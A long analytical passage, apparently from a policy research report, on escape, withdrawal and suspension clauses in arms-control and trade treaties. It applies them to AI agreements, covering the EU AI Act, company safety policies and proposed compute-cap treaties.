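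The negotiators of 1947 discussed another solution. When Australia asked whether the security exception would be exempt from the rules on disputes, an American delegate replied that a country using it would not be violating the charter, but that a country harmed by the action could still seek some kind of redress. Australia accepted this assurance. Under this approach, a government could judge its own emergency but might have to pay compensation for acting on it, much as in Rosendorff and Milner's model. In the steel case, a panel would have had to assess only the exporters' losses, not American security. In a war, however, the same rule could require Ukraine to compensate Russia for cutting off trade.

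## Withdrawal as the last way out

Since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, arms-control negotiators have copied much the same withdrawal clause from one treaty to the next. The clause in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, is typical. Either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and say what the events were. Unlike an escape clause, the provision did not set out how a party could later resume its obligations.

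Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that most withdrawal clauses require no justification, and that the typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms-control treaties do require an explanation, but nearly all of them let the departing state decide whether the extraordinary events that justify withdrawal exist. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* recounts that the legal scholar Egon Schwelb accepted this self-judging reading but insisted that the decision "must nevertheless be made in good faith". The clause does not name anyone to rule on whether a state acted in good faith.

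Governments seldom leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period had any withdrawals. Many withdrawals were routine, as when a foreign ministry cleared out obsolete agreements or a state replaced an old treaty with a revised one. His figures leave out two-party treaties such as the ABM Treaty, so we can learn little from them about how often nuclear powers leave treaties with each other.

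### What notice periods do

If a treaty allows withdrawal but sets no notice period, the default under the Vienna Convention is twelve months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half of the treaties in a sample studied by Koremenos depart from this default. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines the notice periods of 86 agreements, and Finke calculates from its data that four months falls at the 28th percentile. The three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, are therefore among the shorter periods, although these treaties deal with some of the gravest dangers.

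| Treaty | Notice | Use of the exit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan, 1934 | Ended for all parties in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | In force; North Korea's status disputed |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, 2001 | Ended in 2002 |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines (1997) | Six months, but no exit during a war | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, 2025 | In force without these five; Ukraine's suspension disputed |
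| New START (2010) | Three months | None; Russia suspended it in 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* that details such as the length of notice prevent opportunism. Suppose a state has secretly prepared a new weapon and can deploy it on the day its obligation ends, while its rival needs nine months from the first warning to deploy an equivalent. Three months' notice gives the departing state a six-month lead, and a year's notice gives it none. But a long notice period also delays a state that wants to leave because it is in danger, for instance from a country outside the treaty. Governments that expect to leave only in an extreme emergency probably prefer a short notice period.

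A notice period also gives the parties time to bargain. The United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, obtained the changes it wanted and withdrew the notice before it took effect. Helfer considers this tactic sensible when all the parties want common rules and disagree only about which ones. He adds that it works better for powerful states, because their absence matters more to the others.

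A long notice period may outlast domestic pressure to leave an agreement. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement barred notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. His successor rejoined, and the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days. The delay had much the same effect as a time-limited suspension. The three-year bar had lapsed by the time Trump returned to office in 2025, so his second withdrawal took effect just a year after he gave notice.

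Some states have left organisations that had no withdrawal clause and later rejoined. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and several communist states left the World Health Organization and UNESCO in the 1950s. When they returned, all within a few years, the organisations treated their absence as a pause in participation, and the states often paid part of the dues for the missing years. In effect, the parties created an escape clause after the states had already left.

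### Leaving in order to build

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship tonnage of the main naval powers, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. Japanese naval officers were divided over the ratio from the start. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, accepted it over the objections of his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to smaller warships. The naval staff attacked Prime Minister Hamaguchi for accepting it, and an ultranationalist shot him that November.

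Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one party's departure ended it for everybody two years later. The parties met in London during the notice period, but Japan demanded equal limits, failed to get them and walked out in January 1936. The notice period therefore led to negotiations, as intended, but to no agreement with Japan. It also gave Japan time to prepare, because the treaty restricted building ships but not designing them. Japan was already planning the battleship *Yamato*, almost twice the treaty's maximum size, and began building it in 1937.

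The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, explaining that terrorists and hostile states were seeking weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them. According to Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, it left because its planned missile defences would have violated the treaty. He found that having to give reasons restrained neither the United States nor North Korea, and that neither suffered negative consequences for leaving its treaty.

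That judgement came too early. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on missiles with several warheads, the day after the ABM Treaty ended. In 2018 President Putin presented a new generation of nuclear weapons, designed to get past missile defences, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the other side often responds to withdrawal from an arms treaty by building weapons, which takes years.

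### Has North Korea left?

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors had demanded access to two suspected nuclear sites. The United States opened talks, and on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. On 10 January 2003 it revoked the suspension. It claimed that only one day of notice remained, so it would be out of the treaty the next day.

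The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal and resuming it ten years later. Many lawyers therefore hold that North Korea had to give three months' notice again. Even if they are right, its January 2003 announcement might count as a new notice, in which case it left that April. Those who deny that it has left need a further argument, such as that it never properly notified every party, or that a state already in breach can't escape its obligations by leaving. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal. Successive conferences of the treaty's members avoided ruling on the question.

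The answer would decide whether North Korea's six nuclear tests broke the NPT, but not whether other countries could respond. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argued in an interview that Helfer quotes that leaving the treaty did not take a country "off the hook of the Security Council". The Council imposed sanctions after the first test in 2006, too late for Ahlström to take into account, but they did not stop the tests.

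Helfer uses the NPT to illustrate what he calls temporal opportunism, in which a state takes a treaty's benefits first and leaves before bearing its burdens. A member can build a civilian nuclear industry with foreign help, give ninety days' notice and turn the industry to making weapons. Investment treaties guard against similar behavior. Under the American model treaty of 2004, neither party can leave for ten years, and existing investments stay protected for another ten after the treaty ends. The NPT has no comparable limits on departure. One proposal before the 2005 review conference would have required a departing state to justify its decision at a special meeting of the members, which would at least have made the statement of reasons harder to treat as a formality.

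### Suspending a treaty that has no suspension clause

New START let the United States and Russia each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and inspect the other's bases. On 21 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. It promised to stay within the limits but refused inspections, and accused the United States of breaching the treaty and of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. The treaty allowed withdrawal, after notice, but not suspension.

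Withdrawal would have freed the United States from the limits as well. By suspending, Russia kept an agreed ceiling on American weapons and gave up only the part it disliked. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped providing its own data in return, so neither side could check on the ground whether the other was keeping to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing binding to replace it.

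Russia had done this before, in 2007, when it suspended the treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe, which also had no suspension clause. It did not resume participation before formally withdrawing in 2023. Both times Russia alone set the conditions for its return. The parties had not agreed on when the suspension would end, what Russia would owe in return or how it would resume participation, and such terms are most of what distinguishes using an escape clause from breaching a treaty.

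Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention is a harder case. The convention bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Article 20 lets a party leave six months after giving notice and a full explanation, but a party at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The first five states to leave cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five were out by the end of February 2026.

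Ukraine could not follow them because it was already at war. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its circumstances when it joined. Several other parties objected that the convention doesn't allow this. They have the better argument on the text. The drafters evidently foresaw that a party at war might want to use mines again, since they wrote a paragraph to prevent it, and suspension would let that party do so anyway.

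The political effects are less clear. If states cannot withdraw during a war, any state that fears one has a reason to leave in peacetime, as Russia's neighbours did. With a wartime escape clause, they might have stayed in the treaty and held no mines until they were attacked. But mines are mainly useful in war, so a ban that parties could suspend whenever they were attacked would apply only when they had little reason to break it.

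### Why there is an exit but no temporary escape

Rosendorff and Milner attribute the absence of escape clauses in arms control agreements to leaders facing less domestic uncertainty, but they don't measure that uncertainty separately. They infer it from the missing clauses, assuming their theory is correct, so the missing clauses can't also be evidence for the theory.

The withdrawals also seem to have followed domestic political pressure. The Japanese navy took part in the Washington negotiations, and its quarrel over the result helped to destroy the treaty. In the United States, Republicans in Congress had campaigned for missile defence for years, and George W. Bush ran for president on it in 2000. But these pressures were not temporary. An escape clause helps a government that expects to want the treaty again soon, and neither Japan in 1934 nor the Bush administration in 2001 expected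 that.

A rival explanation is that even a brief lapse can bring a lasting military gain. In the worked example of the trade model, a year of cooperation was worth 2 to each government, a year of conflict was worth 0, and the partner's loss ended with the year of the escape. Suppose instead that a one-year lapse leaves the partner 3 worse off in every later year, because the treaty's limits prevent it from catching up. Staying in the treaty is then worth −1 a year to the partner. If it can restore the balance by leaving and building weapons, it gets 0 and should leave. With a discount factor of 0.8, it would stay only for a payment worth at least 5, and few governments would accept a permanent military disadvantage at any price.

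The partner therefore loses the patience on which the trade clause depends. A clause can restore that patience by letting the partner match whatever the escaping state builds or by making that state dismantle it. If this explanation is right, temporary escapes should appear in arms control where one of these remedies is practical.

The naval treaties fit that prediction. The Washington treaty had a real escape clause. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, after notifying the others, who would then consult about adjusting their own. The London treaty of 1930 let a party exceed its limits if a non-member's shipbuilding threatened it, and the others could then build more in proportion. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so rivals had time to respond. In 1938, when Japan would not reveal the size of its new ships, the United States,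 Britain and France used a similar clause to raise their own limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Japan was outside the treaty by then, and the clause let the remaining members adjust without abandoning it.

A revised treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in 1999, set ceilings on the heavy weapons in each country but allowed temporary deployments above them, because these could be reversed. The limit was 459 extra tanks in exceptional circumstances. The revision never entered into force because NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, so there was no test of whether countries would withdraw the extra tanks on time.

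These clauses are few, but their triggers were war and a rival's construction. Neither the Washington nor the London clause let a government exceed its limits because its shipyards or voters demanded it. This weakens a reply Rosendorff and Milner could make, that interwar disarmament also called for flexibility because naval budgets and shipyard jobs made it unusually contentious at home.

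## Whether flexible treaties lead to deeper cooperation

Arms control has produced too few temporary escape clauses to show whether they help governments cooperate. Trade offers better evidence, because governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements, most of which include some way to raise tariffs again. If Rosendorff and Milner are right, governments should join more readily and promise more when an agreement has an escape clause, and they should use the clause when pressure at home rises.

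### Do governments with a way out promise more?

In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Kucik and Reinhardt studied antidumping, which they regard as the trade regime's chief flexibility provision. The WTO allows all its members to impose antidumping duties, but only some have the domestic law and officials needed to run the investigations. Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter tariff bindings and charged lower tariffs in practice.

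A simple comparison of countries with and without such a law could not have shown this, because countries choose whether to pass one. Suppose 50 of 100 countries favor open trade and charge tariffs of 10 per cent, while the other 50 are wary of it and charge 30 per cent. Forty of the open countries have an antidumping law, perhaps because they trade more and employ more trade lawyers, but only ten of the wary ones do. The average tariff is then 14 per cent in countries with a law and 26 per cent in countries without one, even though the law has no effect on tariffs.

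This selection problem can also hide a real effect. A government that expects its industries to demand protection has more reason than most to want an antidumping law, and is also less willing to cut tariffs. If having the law leads it to cut them from 30 per cent to 20, it will still look more protectionist than a neighbor under less pressure that charges 10 per cent and never needed a law.

Kucik and Reinhardt tried to address this by modelling both why countries adopt antidumping laws and what they promise. They found that joining the WTO also makes a country more likely to adopt a law, so the influence runs both ways. This kind of correction usually requires a factor that leads countries to adopt the law but is otherwise unrelated to their tariffs. Such a factor is hard to find here because the size of a country's trade and the strength of its industries probably affect both.

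Antidumping is also an awkward test of Rosendorff and Milner's model, because a government that uses it owes its partners no compensation. The result supports the idea that flexibility makes governments more willing to commit, but not that using that flexibility must carry a substantial penalty. Beshkar and Bond consider it consistent with their own model, assuming that a country that already has the law can prove its case with less effort and can therefore accept a lower cap.

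### Ambitious agreements contain more ways out

A country joining the WTO has to accept most of its rules as they are. The parties to a preferential trade agreement, which gives members better access to one another's markets than outsiders get, choose both how far to open their markets and how easily they can go back on that commitment. In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) compared 587 of these agreements, signed between 1945 and 2009.

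The study measured depth by counting up to 48 provisions on matters such as services, foreign investment, patents and product standards. It measured flexibility by which of four kinds of relief an agreement allowed: safeguards, antidumping duties, duties against subsidised imports, and restrictions during balance-of-payments trouble. Of the 587 agreements, 260 allowed all four and 73 allowed none.

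The statistical model (an ordered probit, which suits outcomes that come in ranks) accounted for the members' size, wealth, trade and form of government. It estimated that the deepest agreements were 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to include all four kinds of relief, with a margin of error from 52 to 71. The deepest agreements also gave members about eight more years to phase out their tariffs.

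This strong association has two possible explanations. Governments may sign deep agreements only because they can escape from them, as Rosendorff and Milner argue. Or deep agreements may threaten more industries, whose lobbies then demand flexibility as compensation. Baccini and colleagues don't test which is right, but they suspect that in preferential agreements depth leads to flexibility, because negotiators usually announce how ambitious an agreement will be long before they discuss its safeguards.

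Data on signed agreements can't easily show whether flexibility leads to deeper cooperation, because they leave out failed negotiations. Suppose governments open ten ambitious negotiations and are willing to include an escape clause in five. All five of those succeed, but only one of the others does, so researchers find six deep agreements, five of them flexible. They would find the same if governments had opened only six negotiations, all certain to succeed with or without a clause, and lobbies had won a clause in five.

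Both measures also count provisions, so long, detailed agreements tend to score higher on each. The relationship held when Baccini and colleagues left out the 147 agreements with no depth, controlled for the general trend towards deeper and more flexible agreements, and looked separately at agreements between rich and poor countries. But none of these checks fully removes the effect of length.

The link between depth and flexibility was much weaker among democracies. Shallow agreements between democracies averaged 2.88 of the four kinds of relief, compared with 1.95 in other shallow agreements. In deep agreements, the averages were almost the same, at 3.57 and 3.64. Baccini and colleagues explain this by the need to hide protection from voters. Voters can see that an ordinary tariff taxes consumers, but few follow antidumping cases, so a democratic government wants tools like antidumping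 even in a shallow agreement. If so, some of the flexibility in trade agreements exists because voters are unlikely to notice it, and has little to do with making deeper cooperation possible.

Governments also put restrictions on the relief they allowed. Some agreements allowed safeguards only while tariffs were being phased out, or tied antidumping duties to the WTO's rules. Going from none of the four kinds of relief to all four raised the chance that an agreement had at least one such restriction by 83 percentage points. Part of this increase is automatic, since an agreement can't restrict a safeguard it doesn't contain, but the pattern held when the researchers dropped the agreements with no relief. The pattern fits Rosendorff and Milner's view that governments guard against overuse, although these restrictions limit when a government may escape and don't penalize it for escaping.

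### Flexibility through modest promises

A government can also keep its freedom by promising little. If it promises to keep a tariff at or below 40 per cent but charges 10, it can quadruple the tariff without invoking an escape clause. Beshkar and Bond used the tariffs that 106 WTO members charged in 2007 to measure how often this was possible, and compared the result with the use of safeguards between 1995 and 2010.

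| Situation | Share of product lines | Share of imports by value |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff below the binding | 54% | 22% |
| Tariff at the binding | 24% | 65% |
| No binding | 22% | 13% |
| Safeguard investigation started | 0.39% | 1.28% |
| Safeguard applied | 0.16% | 0.82% |

For over half of all product lines, then, governments could raise tariffs without an escape clause, but these lines accounted for less than a quarter of imports. Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015) report in *Tariff binding and overhang* that the United States, the EU and Japan had almost no room to raise tariffs within their bindings, while 17 per cent of countries had room on every bound product. The large importers, whose tariffs do the most harm to other countries, made the tightest commitments and would need an escape clause to exceed them.

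Beshkar and Bond find the same pattern among products. The more power a country had over the world price of a product, the less likely it was to have room to raise its tariff without exceeding the binding, and the more likely it was to have used a safeguard. Between the low and high ends of market power, the estimated chance of a safeguard rose from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent on one measure and from 0.05 to 1 per cent on another. This supports their view that the clause replaces a loose promise where one would be dangerous. But low tariffs may increase a country's measured market power by drawing in more imports. They corrected for this in studying the level of the bindings but not in studying safeguards.

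Evidence on political instability complicates the argument. Beshkar and colleagues found that politically unstable countries had higher tariff bindings, as one would expect if governments promise less when they can't foresee the pressure they will face. In Beshkar and Bond's later data, unstable countries were not reliably more likely to use safeguards. These governments seem to have prepared for trouble by making weaker commitments, although they differ from stable ones in many other ways. If an escape clause had fully addressed their worries, they should have been able to accept lower bindings.

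### Uncertain governments sign less

Domestic political uncertainty might also stop governments from signing at all. *When Win-Sets Turn Volatile*, a draft paper by Biffi and Winkler, starts from Putnam's idea of a win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. In unsettled times this range keeps shifting, so a negotiator can't tell whether a deal acceptable today will still be acceptable in two years. Biffi and Winkler suggest this is one reason the number of new preferential trade agreements fell from about 28 a year in 1990–2004 to 16 a year in 2005–2020.

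The study examined whether pairs of countries had signed an agreement in each year from 1990 to 2020. It measured uncertainty with an index based on the Economist Intelligence Unit's country reports, and controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year. A country at the 10th percentile of uncertainty was 1.5 times as likely to sign as one at the 90th. Uncertainty mattered more where several institutions, such as a second chamber or a strong court, could block a decision.

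These estimates call for caution. According to the draft, a country whose uncertainty had risen for three years running was 80 per cent less likely to sign, but the coefficient in its results implies a fall of about 46 per cent. Counting pairs of countries also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because one agreement among ten countries makes 45 pairs, each of which enters the data twice. Baccini and colleagues therefore counted each agreement once.

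Biffi and Winkler also examined whether uncertain governments write different agreements. They counted provisions that let the parties review and adjust their obligations later, such as joint committees and public consultations. More uncertainty went with more of these provisions in countries where policy emerges from wide public discussion, and with fewer in countries where it doesn't. They suggest that governments in the second group may rely on ordinary safeguards instead, but they don't test this. They use the number of escape provisions only to explain the number of review provisions.

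Their main result leaves two possibilities open for Rosendorff and Milner's argument. Escape clauses may reduce the effect of uncertainty, which would otherwise be even larger, or they may do little to reassure governments. Here too, nobody can check whether a clause would have led governments to sign the agreements that were never signed.

### When governments use the way out

In *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements* (2013), Bown and Crowley examined whether shocks lead a government to use a treaty's escape provisions. To test a model that Bagwell and Staiger published in 1990, they studied American antidumping and safeguard tariffs against 49 trading partners in 283 industries from 1997 to 2006. In the model, a surge of imports increases a government's immediate gain from cheating, while the value of future cooperation stays the same. A treaty that allowed no extra protection during the surge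 would collapse, so its members tolerate a temporary tariff increase.

The table gives the estimated chance that the United States would impose a new antidumping duty on a given country and industry in a given year. Each row after the first shows that chance when one factor is raised by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that factor typically varies.

| Condition | Chance of a new duty |
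|---|---|
| Average conditions | 0.17% |
| Imports have grown faster | 0.23% |
| Supply and demand respond less to price | 0.32% |
| Imports are usually more volatile | 0.04% |
| The dollar has strengthened | 0.20% |

The results match the model. A country gains most from a tariff when buyers and foreign sellers respond little to the price, and an increase in imports is most alarming in an industry where imports are normally steady. The pattern was similar when Bown and Crowley added safeguards to the analysis. They also controlled for the size and concentration of each industry, which affect its political influence, and the import variables remained at least as important.

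The finding on import growth is weaker evidence for the model than the finding on prices. Trade law requires evidence that imports have injured the industry, so officials who simply applied the law would produce the same result on import growth, but the law doesn't require them to consider prices. The finding on volatility was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test that allowed for correlated errors within industries and within countries. The study also covers only one country, which is very powerful.

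Even after a surge in imports, the chance of a new duty was only about one in 430. But the duties that the United States did impose averaged about 90 per cent, and antidumping and safeguard measures covered 4 to 6 per cent of the types of product it imported. Ordinary tariff rates don't normally include antidumping duties, so a country can bind its tariffs at a low level, charge even less on most goods and still protect a few industries heavily. It might even promise too much because it expects to impose such duties later. Kucik and Reinhardt's finding of lower applied tariffs is good evidence of deeper cooperation only if the extra duties don't cancel out the difference.

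### Restraint in a shared crisis

Governments sometimes hold back from protection when the pressure for it is greatest. In *Cooperation in Hard Times*, Davis and Pelc (2017) studied antidumping, anti-subsidy and safeguard investigations by 29 governments between 1996 and 2011, counting the EU as one. They scored each country from 0 to 6 each year by counting its crises in banking, the currency, the stock market, inflation, domestic debt and foreign debt. Indonesia scored 6 in 1998, and the United States 2 in 2008. They compared each country's record on a product with its own record in other years, so lasting differences between countries or industries could not explain the result.

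A crisis at home made a government more likely to open an investigation the following year, as the theory predicts. But the effect was weaker when other large economies were also in crisis. Governments opened far more investigations in 1999 and 2001 than in 2008.

Davis and Pelc attribute this to fear of retaliation. When every government is under pressure, one new tariff may set off many others, and countries in recession badly need their exports. Davis and Pelc point to the Smoot–Hawley tariff of 1930, an American tariff increase that provoked retaliation abroad. Members of Congress mentioned Smoot–Hawley much more often in 1997 and 2009, when crises were widespread, but not during the American recession of 2001. Governments could legally have used a great deal of protection. Davis and Pelc cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 7.7 per cent if every country raised its tariffs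 to its bindings.

This is hard to reconcile with Rosendorff and Milner's model. In the worked example, a government had more to gain from escaping when its partner was escaping too. In practice, a government that uses its legal right to escape apparently risks a reaction beyond the consequences specified in the treaty.

The evidence that governments restrain protection during shared crises comes mainly from the Asian financial crisis and the recession of 2008–2009. During that recession, governments also rescued banks and car makers, which may have reduced demand for tariffs. The surge in safeguards in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a shared crisis doesn't always produce restraint. A glut in one industry, such as steel, may spread protection because one country's tariffs divert exports to others, whereas a general recession gives every government exports to protect.

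### Do flexible treaties last longer?

Rosendorff and Milner's central claim is that an escape clause keeps a treaty in force, but none of these studies measures that directly. Withdrawals are so rare that the effect is hard to measure. Biffi and Winkler calculate that, excluding the United Kingdom, fewer than 5 per cent of countries have ever withdrawn from a preferential trade agreement. If 5 per cent of the 73 agreements without any of the four kinds of relief had lost a member, researchers would have about four cases to compare with the rest.

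Counting breaches as well as withdrawals would provide more cases, but the selection problem would remain. Governments that expect trouble have the most reason to ask for an escape clause, so flexible agreements may face more pressure than rigid ones. They could therefore break down as often as rigid ones even if the clause had prevented several breakdowns.

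## Ways out in existing AI commitments and in proposed AI treaties

Governments have signed too few AI agreements for anyone to run such tests on them yet. But the existing texts and proposed treaties show which ways out their drafters thought necessary. Most exclude some conduct from the start or let a party leave permanently, and few allow temporary escape.

### A treaty with an exclusion and a law with an escape clause

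The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. Its parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. These are standing exceptions, so a government that relies on them doesn't have to announce anything or say when it will stop.

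Article 35 lets any party denounce (formally withdraw from) the convention at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period, so a notice received on 10 January takes effect on 1 May. The convention doesn't let a party suspend its obligations temporarily. This matters less because many of the emergencies that lead governments to suspend obligations concern security, which the convention already leaves out.

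The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, does contain a temporary escape. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company selling such a system, for example one that screens job applicants, will first have to complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a particular system onto its market before the assessment is finished, "for exceptional reasons of public security" or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure. The EU calls this a derogation, in the broad sense of a permitted departure from a rule.

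The permission lasts only while the company completes the assessment, and the authority can grant it only after concluding that the system meets the requirements. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission then finds the permission unjustified, the authority has to withdraw it. In urgent cases, the police may start using a system without permission and ask for it during or after use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system and discard the results.

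Article 46 thus sets conditions for its use, limits how long an exemption can last, and provides for review of whether the exemption is justified. It doesn't require a state to give up anything in return, but that requirement is less necessary than it would be in a treaty between rivals, because the Commission and the EU's courts can enforce the rules against member states.

### Promises that need no way out

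On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It is not a law, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company that stops complying breaks no legal obligation, so it doesn't need an escape clause. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point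 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a government did that, the companies would have a reason to ask for exemptions.

The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold a regular dialogue on AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that Beijing's version says "AI" where Washington's says "SI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. These talks and warnings don't restrict either country's AI development, so neither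 has much need for an escape clause.

The most recent commitment comes closer to a limit. According to Bessent, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Although "always" sounds absolute, each government could decide for itself which actions are major. A vague term like this, or like "fundamental disequilibrium" in the Bretton Woods agreement, can give governments much the same freedom as an escape clause.

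### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have also written their own safety policies, promising not to release certain dangerous models without suitable safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

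The reasoning is that if criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second model with similar abilities adds less danger than the first did. The provision looks like an escape clause, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, gives up nothing to use it and has no deadline for restoring its old safeguards. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, having an escape clause of that kind is no better than having none.

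OpenAI's clause is somewhat harder to abuse than that. Outsiders can see that a competitor has released a model, even if they can't easily judge its safeguards, whereas they can't observe political pressure on a government. The promise to remain stricter than the competitor also prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but the least careful company can still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a careless rival's rate 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 if it judged that overall risk would barely change, and so could every other company with the same clause.

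Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in stages. In the first version, in 2023, it pledged to pause the training of more powerful models whenever safeguards fell behind. That version allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version also let Anthropic lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk.

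In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A rival's progress used to be a reason for using an exception, but it now limits the promise itself, so Anthropic has no exception to invoke or announce when a rival catches up. Governments do something similar in trade when they commit to maximum tariffs far above the rates they charge.

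No other party has a legal claim on these promises. Exporters complain when a country uses a trade safeguard, but a company's competitors gain if it keeps its promise to pause and have no reason to complain if it doesn't. The main penalty for breaking the promise is public criticism.

### Four proposals for a treaty

Researchers have thought more about how states would leave an AI treaty than about how they might suspend one. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the same limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable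 than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Their draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms and puts large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but public AI safety institutes would examine the models, and governments would have to stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. Finke proposes an agreement on a compute limit.

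| Proposal | How long it lasts | Notice for withdrawal | What happens to a state that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No end date | 6 months, with a statement of reasons | It is free of the treaty |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months | It gives up its large groups of AI chips, and other states may still act against it |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
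| Finke | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 4 months | It is free of the agreement |

None of the four lets a single state temporarily exceed the limit. Miotti's withdrawal clause follows the arms-control formula of "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests" almost word for word, and the draft names no one to review a state's decision to withdraw.

The emergency article in Miotti's draft requires states to prepare and rehearse plans for shutting down dangerous AI development quickly. An emergency would therefore tighten the rules, whereas trade and human-rights treaties loosen them in emergencies. The draft is flexible in that its members would review the threshold at least once a year, and a future agency could lift the ban given compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Any such relaxation would apply to every state.

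### MIRI's Article XV

Article XV of the MIRI draft begins with the same formula as Miotti's but requires much more of a state that leaves. During the twelve months' notice, the state must help the other members certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It must also hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips, and every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover even modest installations.

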